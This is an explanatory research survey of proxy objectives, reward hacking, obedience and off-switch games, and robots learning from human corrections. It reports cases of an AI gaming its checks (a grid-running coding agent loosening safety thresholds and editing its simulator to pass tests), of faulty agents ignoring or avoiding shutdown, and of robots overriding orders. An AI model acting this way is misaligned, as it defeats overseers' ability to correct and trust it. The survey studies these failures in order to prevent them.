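When developers control the expert, they can instead remove its private knowledge before it gives demonstrations. Self-driving systems often learn in simulation from a programmed expert that knows the exact position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, including those out of sight. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted such an expert to what the student's cameras could see, slowed it down at night and in heavy rain, and made it keep wider margins. When the same student network was trained on the same amount of data from the modified expert, its driving score rose from 22.51 to 34.05 on long routes and from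 83.56 to 84.94 on short ones. The expert's performance stayed the same.

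## What optimisation does to a feature the objective omits

Once training has produced a reward, an agent looks for behaviour that scores highly on it. If the reward omits something people care about, the agent can often score higher by sacrificing it, because it takes up money, time or space that the agent could spend on the features in its objective. Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values.

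### Two goods and one budget

Suppose an agent divides a budget of 10 between food, $x_1$, and medicine, $x_2$, for a town. The town needs both, so its true utility is $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$, which falls without limit as either good approaches zero. The agent maximises only $\ln x_1$, which is a *proxy*, or stand-in, for the true objective.

| Food | Medicine | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
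| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | −6.91 |

The town starts with too little food but more than enough medicine, so increasing food from 1 to 5 raises true utility from 2.20 to 3.22. Increasing it further to 9.9999 adds only another 0.69 to the agent's proxy score but lowers true utility to about −6.9. Someone who checked early would have seen both the agent's score and the town's welfare rise.

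### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this must happen. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and their utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with each one. The agent's proxy is continuous and increasing too, but depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The agent optimises completely, so its proxy score approaches the highest feasible one.

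If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its proxy.

That might still leave people better off than before, so the main theorem adds a condition. For each utility level $u$, take the set of states that are affordable and at least that good, ignoring the floors:

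$$K_u = \{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}.$$

Suppose every $K_u$ is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Then moving the world far enough in any one direction either makes it infeasible or brings its true utility below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in this case, for every $u$, every such proxy and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that if $b_k < B$, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower. They also prove that if some $K_u$ isn't compact, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

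The guarantee relies on compactness, which ensures that among the states in $K_u$ that respect the floors, one has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the agent can lower that attribute a little further from there and raise one in its proxy. The new state scores higher than anything in $K_u$, so an agent that approaches the highest possible score must leave $K_u$. In the town, the most food anyone can buy while keeping true utility at 2.20 is 9, and the agent can afford more than that.

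The example fits the model exactly if we measure each good by its logarithm, $s_i = \ln x_i$. Utility is then $s_1 + s_2$, the constraint is $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} \le 10$, and the attribute for medicine can fall without limit.

| Assumption | What it does | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every attribute raises the cost | Cutting medicine always pays for more food | The agent gains nothing by cutting medicine |
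| People want more of every attribute | Losing medicine is always a loss | People may not mind the cut |
| The agent optimises completely | It goes past the best allocation | It may stop while people are still better off |
| Every $K_u$ is compact | Trades that start out worthwhile eventually stop being so | Some trades stay worthwhile however far they go |
| The floor is low enough | The loss can outweigh the gain | The floor stops the loss |

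Compactness often comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as $(\partial U/\partial s_i)/(\partial C/\partial s_i)$, the extra utility per extra unit of resources. They show that compactness holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive number.

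### Losses that have a limit

The last row of the table matters a great deal in practice. If a law required the town to keep at least 2 units of medicine, the agent would stop at 8 units of food, and true utility would be 2.77, higher than at the start. With a floor of 0.5, true utility would end at 1.56, lower than at the start. Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if floors were low enough, which they may not be.

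Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible level, even though a proxy can do harm when misery has a limit. Neth instead proposes *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. If Actual Balance holds and optimisation settles into a final state, people end up worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The town meets this condition whenever the floor for medicine is below 1. Actual Balance is more useful for most real cases because it requires only a ranking of outcomes and no infinite losses.

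The loss is limited even in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration. Their content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, optimising any pair of attributes eventually left total utility below where it started. But total utility can't fall without limit, because pushing an attribute such as diversity below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. Strictly, this breaks the model's assumption that raising any attribute uses more resources.

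### What the remedies require

One remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* lets the objective refer to the full state. People still specify the value of only a few attributes, but the agent must hold all the others constant. If the proxy equals true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. In the town, the agent would have to leave medicine at 9 and so couldn't increase food, which means it would do neither harm nor good.

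This means people don't have to say how much medicine matters, but the agent must be able to detect that medicine is running out. If it represents a full clinic and an empty one the same way, it can't deliberately keep the clinic stocked.

The other remedy is to update the objective over time. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and either give the agent a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because an agent could destroy a lot of medicine for a tiny gain in food before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. If people always choose the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity, true utility then keeps rising until the $J+1$ highest sensitivities are equal. In the town, sensitivity is $1/x_i$. The sensitivity of food starts at 1 and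 that of medicine at 1/9, so food is the right objective until both sensitivities reach 1/5, which happens at the best allocation.

Each proxy can be small, but over time people may need to include any of the $L$ attributes, so the agent must be able to represent all of them. People must also know which attributes currently matter most. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding strategy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse overall. The agent then doesn't need to represent medicine at all, but someone has to notice the decline and be able to stop the agent, which the next section discusses.

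An objective can include every feature and still fail if it weights them wrongly. An agent that maximised $99 \ln x_1 + \ln x_2$ would buy 9.9 units of food and 0.1 of medicine, for a true utility of −0.01. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that increase in every attribute people care about. When the feasible states are bounded, some such proxy leads an ever more powerful optimiser to a human value of $\eta$ or less if and only if there is a state with human value at most $\eta$ where no attribute can rise without another falling. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper proves that such proxies exist, but it does not show that training is likely to produce one.

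### When an omission does no harm

An agent has no reason to sacrifice an omitted feature that doesn't compete with the included ones. If the town had separate budgets for food and medicine, and the agent couldn't move money between them, it would gain nothing by cutting medicine. It could still reduce the supply of medicine by accident, since its objective gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

The omitted feature may also rise along with one the objective includes. If suppliers sold food and medicine only in equal bundles, the agent would stop at 5 of each, which is the best allocation. But this protection would end if the agent found a supplier who sold food separately. The robots and imitators in earlier sections failed in a similar way when their own behaviour broke a correlation that had held in training.

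Sacrificing the omitted feature sometimes raises true utility at every point. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is $x + 2y$, the total $x + y$ can't exceed 5, and the proxy is $y$. Maximising $y$ drives $x$ to its minimum, but each unit of $x$ lost makes room for a unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much. If the proxy were $x$ instead, maximising it would lower true utility.

It may seem safer to give the agent a moderate target instead of telling it to maximise something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out a problem with this. Suppose an agent should keep widget production $v$ at 15 and gets a reward of $-(v-15)^2$. Its expected reward is

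$$-\operatorname{var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v] - 15)^2.$$

An ordinary factory can meet the target on average, which makes the second term zero. To reduce the variance as well, the agent might build spare capacity or take control of its suppliers. In the town, an agent with a food target of 5 could still spend the medicine budget on guarding the grain. How far it would go depends on the remaining variance and what else it could do with the money, so a moderate target reduces the incentive but doesn't always remove it.

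### Why an unhackable proxy is rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe whatever path optimisation takes. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy is unhackable, a policy that scores higher on it never scores lower on the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable, because cleaning one more of the other two rooms adds at least as much value as skipping the kitchen loses. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth 2.

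The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, and does so with probability one half, it earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning all small variations on some policy, then two unhackable reward functions either rank all the policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

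$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each delivery of food or medicine and the proxy counts only food. Adding one food delivery and removing two of medicine raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. Whenever two rewards favour different directions of change, some small change improves one and worsens the other, and an open set of policies contains that change. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because they contain an open set too.

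For any finite list of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition on visit counts, which was missing from the original theorem. But training won't necessarily find such a proxy.

A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked in practice, either. The definition counts any reversal in how the proxy and the true reward rank two policies, however small, including cases where a policy that is excellent by the true reward scores badly on the proxy. Missing such a policy is little cause for concern because, as Skalse and colleagues note, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-written proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.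 A narrower definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), fits the practical worry better. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts hacking only when the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

### How much information a safe objective needs

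*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much a designer would have to specify to avoid disaster when an objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding agent runs a power grid, and its proxy objective rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

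Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences, such as a robot falling over and lying still. $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward when a highly capable agent maximises an objective chosen without that information, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward it gets. They expect $\bar V$ to be far below $V_0$, because a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world. They call an expected reward catastrophic if it is below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

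Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy. If a fully capable agent that maximises $\hat r$ stays at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two biased coins with these probabilities of heads. It typically grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The number $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Most outcomes a designer might list will turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs to list roughly $1/p$ of them.

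Whether this number is impractically large depends on the inputs. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is then 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is easily practical. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the whole list could take millions or billions of times as much. For $D$ to reach one terabyte in this example, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

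The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. It assumes, too, that what people want is independent of what the agent can bring about. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, but the groups are still independent of each other. Human preferences have more structure than that. For example, if the true reward were a weighted sum of 1,000 yes-or-no features that the agent represents, 1,000 weights would determine the value of all $2^{1000}$ combinations. The bound therefore applies best to an agent that does not represent the features it would need to generalise from one outcome to another.

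Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it weakly enough. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies would sometimes turn out better than others, some proxy beats $V_0$ at some strength of optimisation. In the town, a proxy that ignores medicine likewise helps until the agent has bought 5 units of food. Both theorems about required information concern an objective that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continually updating the objective would prevent a catastrophe.

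## When an agent cannot explain an order or a correction

If an agent's objective leaves something out, people can still give it an order, push its arm aside or switch it off. But an agent that learns from people treats each of these actions as evidence about what they want, and it can use that evidence only to compare objectives it can consider. These objectives make up its *hypothesis space*, which is *misspecified* if it doesn't include the true objective.

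When a person acts for a reason the agent cannot represent, the agent may take an order for a mistake and ignore it, or take a corrective push for a request for something else and learn the wrong lesson. A better-designed agent can recognize that none of the objectives it can represent explains what the person did, and stop to ask.

### Orders that no objective can explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) models a person who supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta^\top \phi(a)$. The person knows the weights θ, but the robot has to estimate them from the person's orders so far. It then takes the action that its estimate ranks highest, which may not be the one just ordered.

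Such a robot can do better than its owner, because people sometimes order the wrong thing. Milli and her co-authors call the average gain over blind obedience the *autonomy advantage*. They prove that if the robot's model is right and it makes the best use of the orders, this advantage is never negative. The best robot is blindly obedient only if the person never makes mistakes. People in the paper follow the Boltzmann rule, but its β is a temperature, the inverse of β as defined here. Its simulations use a temperature of 2, so β is 0.5 here. When one of two actions is better by one unit of reward, a person with this β orders it 62% of the time.

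Some orders, however, make no sense under any weights. In the paper's example, three actions, which we can think of as driving slowly, at medium speed and fast, have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). They are worth $-(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, 0 and $\theta_1+\theta_2$. Driving fast is best if the sum of the weights is positive, and driving slowly is best if it is negative. Medium speed never beats both of the others, so a robot that acts on inferred weights will not follow an order to drive at medium speed.

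The exception is when the weights sum to zero. All three speeds are then worth 0, and the robot may obey, depending on how it breaks ties. This happens when medium speed is the first order, because the weights that best fit that order sum to zero. But if the person has already ordered the robot to drive fast once, the best-fitting sum is positive, and the robot drives fast when told to drive at medium speed.

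The person may have had a good reason to order medium speed. Suppose the weights sum to 1, but driving fast also frightens the cat, which subtracts 2 from its value. Driving slowly is then worth −1, medium speed 0 and driving fast 1 − 2 = −1, so medium speed is best. A robot with a feature for the cat could learn this from orders, but one without that feature treats the order as an error and overrides it.

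### What missing features do to obedience

Milli and her co-authors simulated robots that had too few features or too many. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the right ones, and they still did better than blindly obedient robots. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been. Their autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning people would have been better off with a robot that did as it was told.

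In the extreme case, a robot has a single feature and can only aim to maximize or minimize it. If it has ten actions to choose from, it can explain only an order to take the action with the highest value of that feature or the one with the lowest. If the person's reasons had nothing to do with that feature, the robot could explain about one order in five.

Milli and colleagues conclude that developers should err on the side of too many features. This advice is in tension with the first section's penalty for unnecessary features, which guards against coincidental patterns. In these simulations, extra features did no lasting harm because, with enough orders, the robot learned that their weights were zero. Coincidental patterns are a greater risk when a robot has only a handful of orders to learn from.

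### A trial period of obedience

The same paper proposes a way for a robot to notice that features are missing. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights under which the observed orders are most probable. If it has seen only one order, and some weights would make that order the best action, it obeys. (The proof requires an upper limit on the size of the weights.) So if the robot has the right features, it should agree with nearly every order when it considers that order by itself.

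The robot therefore obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds. For each of these orders, it also works out what it would have done if that order were the only one it had seen. If its choice matches the order almost every time, it switches to acting on its own estimate. Otherwise it keeps obeying. The single-feature robot above would agree with about two orders in ten, so it would keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with all the features did just as well.

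The test fails if the robot cannot tell the person's choices apart. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose software merges a good action and a bad one into a single action, which it always carries out in the bad way. The person chooses the good action in every round of the trial period. The robot has one label for both actions, so it predicts each choice correctly. It passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. This is aliasing of actions instead of situations. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to shut down.

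### A faulty agent and its off switch

In the *Off-Switch Game*, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. According to the summary in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the agent accepts shutdown because the request indicates that shutting down is the best action. Carey examines whether this argument still holds when the agent's reward function contains a bug.

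In Carey's game, the agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent values the risky option at $2 + 52\theta$. This is above 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty agent takes the risky option whatever the person says. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so people lose 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so people lose at least 1.05 on average.

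| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does | What people can get on average |
|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Takes the risky option | A loss |
| Off switch, and the agent decides whether to comply | Ignores the instruction | A loss |
| Off switch with hard-coded compliance | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded compliance, but the agent can avoid the switch | Avoids the switch | A loss |
| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a working agent also does | 0 |

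The figure of 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the person recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. The agent works in 90% of cases, earning 1, and is faulty in the other 10%, when it shuts down and earns 0.

Carey also tries giving the agent, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. The agent's behavior then depends on trivial differences in reward. If avoiding the switch is slightly worse for the agent than going near it, the agent lets people switch it off. If avoiding the switch is slightly better, for instance because the agent can put the switch's parts to another use, the agent avoids the switch.

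The faulty agent in these games represents θ but has the sign of its effect wrong, so the error is not a missing feature. Carey argues that many other mistakes could cause similar trouble. A missing feature is plausibly one of them, since it can also leave an agent confident in a wrong objective. The simulations by Milli and her co-authors give more direct evidence about missing features. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats both papers as limits on the Off-Switch Game, whose result weakens if the person is irrational or the agent overconfident. Private information can also break that result. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof by Garber and colleagues that such information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

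### Putting obedience above the task

Carey wants shutdown to depend on a small module that programmers can verify, so that the agent shuts down even if the rest of the system is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead gives the agent separate rewards for five things, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing the task. The agent maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a loss in the safety rewards.

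This agent doesn't have to understand why someone wants it to stop. If its owner says "stop" as it carries the coffee over a laptop, it stops, even if it has no feature for laptops. But it has to ask for approval before every action, so it loses the advantage of acting autonomously. Nayebi's proof that people benefit also assumes that they switch the agent off whenever, given what they know, acting would be worse than stopping. People who see only part of what the agent is doing may know too little for that to protect them.

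The agent must still represent a lot. To keep the off switch usable, it has to predict whether the switch would work after each action, so it must tell the switch's power cable from other cables. To be truthful, it has to know whether what it says is true. It measures side effects by how much an action changes the expected value of a list of other rewards that designers choose. If none of those rewards depends on the laptop, breaking the laptop does not count as a side effect.

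Nayebi allows for errors in the learned rewards. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or causes a lasting side effect is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total over all possible histories, and $C$ grows as the gaps between the weights shrink. Because the bound uses the largest error, a single missing feature can make it useless. Suppose a statement is true in one situation and false in another, and the learned reward cannot distinguish the two. The truthfulness reward should be +1 in one and −1 in the other, so if everything else is equal, the learned total is wrong by at least $\alpha_3$ in one of them. $C$ is always greater than $1/(2\alpha_3)$, so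 the bound comes to more than 2, which says nothing about a probability. Nayebi accepts that what remains is the ordinary problem of learning each reward accurately, and notes that existing tests of honesty work at the length of a chat but need richer data for agents that work for hours.

### Following a correction without understanding it

An obedient robot can do only as much as the correction can express. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, studied this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After a failure, a person writes one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds that movement to what it would have done, with no change to its network.

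The researchers sorted 133 cases in which one of two such models failed at an instruction. In 22% to 23% of them, the robot went for the right object but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force. A one-sentence correction can fix this kind of error. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot, corrections raised its success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. In most of the other cases, the robot misread the instruction or picked the wrong object, and adding a movement can't make it choose a different one. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30 with or without a correction, because the robot abandoned the plan partway through.

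Because the robot doesn't represent the reason for the extra movement, it can't detect when the movement is unnecessary. On one simulated task, the researchers applied the same correction to all 50 attempts. It fixed five of the nine that had failed but caused eight of the 41 that had succeeded to fail. A single annotator sorted the failures and the researchers wrote the corrections, so the exact proportions are less certain than the limitation itself.

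### Learning the wrong lesson from a push

A robot that learns from corrections can misinterpret one if it has no feature for what the person is correcting. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is carrying coffee too close to them. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it has one for its distance from the table, which the push also happens to reduce. It infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table, and carries it lower from then on.

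The standard learning rule causes this. A robot that gives each trajectory ξ a cost, $\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)$, compares the feature totals of its planned trajectory $\xi_R$ with those of the trajectory after the push, $\xi_H$, and updates its weights by

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

where α sets the speed of learning. If the push lowers the total for height above the table from 10 to 8 and α is 0.1, the penalty on height rises by 0.2. The rule makes the same change whether the person meant to lower the arm or did so by accident. The feature for distance from people can't take a share of the change, because it isn't on the list.

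Almost any push on a robot changes several features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes how Bajcsy and colleagues reduced unintended learning by updating only the feature that changed most. That doesn't help if the robot has no representation of the intended feature, because it will still update whichever of its other features changed most. In the 2026 paper's method, people instead move objects while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the moved object can explain the correction.

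### Estimating confidence along with the objective

Keeping a probability for each objective instead of a single best guess doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities only compare the objectives with one another. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) also have the robot check whether any of its objectives explains the person's behaviour well.

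They do this by treating β as something to estimate. Most methods fix β in advance as a measure of how reliable people are. Here the robot updates a joint belief about θ and β after each trajectory it sees:

$$b'(\theta,\beta) \;\propto\; P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta)\, b(\theta,\beta), \qquad P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\bar\xi} e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\bar\xi)}}.$$

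If some objective makes the person's choice look nearly optimal, a high β fits best. If the choice looks poor under every objective, a β close to zero fits best, which treats the choice as nearly random. The paper calls β the robot's *situational confidence*. Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the formula as doubling β, so the robot considers only weight vectors of length 1.

For example, a robot carrying coffee has two features, height above the table and closeness to a laptop. It considers two objectives, staying low with θ = (1, 0) and avoiding the laptop with θ = (0, 1), and initially assigns each a probability of 1/2. The person can choose among three trajectories.

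| Trajectory | Feature costs (height, laptop) | Chance of choice if the goal is to stay low, β = 5 | Chance of choice if the goal is to avoid the laptop, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, over the laptop | (0, 1) | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| High, clear of the laptop | (1, 0) | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| High, near the laptop, far from the person | (1, 0.8) | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The person picks the last trajectory to keep hot coffee away from their clothes, but the robot has no feature for this. Neither objective explains the choice, but with β fixed at 5, the choice is 2.7 times as likely if the person wants to avoid the laptop as it is if they want the robot to stay low. The robot's belief that the person wants to avoid the laptop therefore rises from 50% to 73%. If the person makes the same choice three times, the robot's belief in this wrong objective reaches 95%, although the chosen trajectory passes close to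 the laptop every time.

Now suppose the robot starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 0 or 5. At β = 0, each of the three trajectories has a one-in-three chance, which is far better than 1.8%. After one choice, the robot gives β = 0 a probability of 96%, and its belief in avoiding the laptop is only 51%. After three such choices, that belief is back to almost exactly 50%. The robot still doesn't know what the person wants, but it has detected this, and its belief about the laptop has hardly changed.

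### Judging a push by the effort it took

Calculating the joint belief takes too long while someone is pushing the robot's arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They assume that people don't push harder than they need to. The robot measures the push $u_H$ and works out the smallest push $u_H^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its estimate of β is then

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\big)},$$

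where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people dislike effort.

For example, suppose a push has only a vertical and a sideways part, λ is 1, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. Someone pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 0.5. A straight downward push of 3 would have lowered the arm just as much, so the wasted effort is 9.25 − 9 = 0.25, and $\hat\beta$ is 4. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the wasted effort is 25 − 9 = 16, and $\hat\beta$ falls to about 0.06. The larger sideways force suggests that the person was trying to change something other than height.

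To decide what counts as a low $\hat\beta$, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded single pushes from them. They then calculated $\hat\beta$ as if the robot had various subsets of the features. The estimates were significantly higher when the subset included the feature the person was correcting. The robot uses these recordings to estimate how likely it is that a new push concerns a feature it has, and scales its learning accordingly, from almost none to full speed.

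### Tests with people

In the main user study, which the 2018 and 2020 papers both report, another 12 people corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup. In half the tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other half it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot could represent the relevant feature in only one of two versions of the task. Everyone used both an ordinary learner and one that estimated its confidence, without knowing how either worked.

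When the robot lacked the feature, estimating confidence brought its final behaviour significantly closer to the goal (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning, including less need to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046).

However, they did not report a significant difference in whether the robot completed the task correctly or understood what they wanted. This fits the design, because a robot that ignores a push to correct the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle. Someone has to teach it the missing feature, as a later section describes. The study was small, and 10 of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds.

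The 2020 paper also applies the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the robot's arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table, and the robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people were avoiding the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it had low confidence in every objective.

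### What a robot can do when it doesn't understand

A robot that is otherwise doing its job well can reasonably ignore a correction it cannot explain, but it can also stop and ask. Bobu and her co-authors suggest asking when a person and a robot are working on something together, and carrying on when the corrections are occasional. Carrying on is risky if the missing feature concerns safety, because a robot that ignores the push away from the person will bring the hot coffee back towards them.

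If the person is steering, the robot can hand back control. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated arm that guesses where its user is heading and helps them get there. They had it follow a path to a goal it didn't know about. Its belief in one of its two known goals quickly went to 1, because that goal explained the movements better than the other, even though neither explained them well. A robot that helped in proportion to its belief would have taken full control and moved towards the wrong place. The arm's confidence in both known goals stayed low throughout, so a robot that relied on confidence would have left the user in charge.

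Other methods look for problems across several pieces of feedback. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), each correction rules out part of the hypothesis space, and the robot can detect when learning has failed because that space never contained the true objective. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares demonstrations feature by feature. A feature that people consistently optimise varies little between demonstrations, so the robot asks for more demonstrations of the features that vary widely. This helps with features that people have neglected to show, but the robot can measure how much a feature varies only if it already has that feature.

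### Noise and missing features look alike

β can be low because the robot lacks a feature or because the person pushed clumsily. The 2020 demonstrations include an example of the second kind. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. The best trajectory by the robot's calculation drops straight down and stays just above the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt more natural. The robot couldn't clearly identify the right objective from a single demonstration, but it could from all 12, because people deviated from the ideal in different ways while sharing the same purpose.

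The robot may also have the wrong theory of how people choose. Bobu and her co-authors say that their method can't distinguish this from a missing feature, since people's behaviour looks improbable in both cases. The robot would get the same low estimate every time from a person who always pushes it at an angle because of a stiff shoulder as from one who always pushes it away from an object that the robot doesn't represent.

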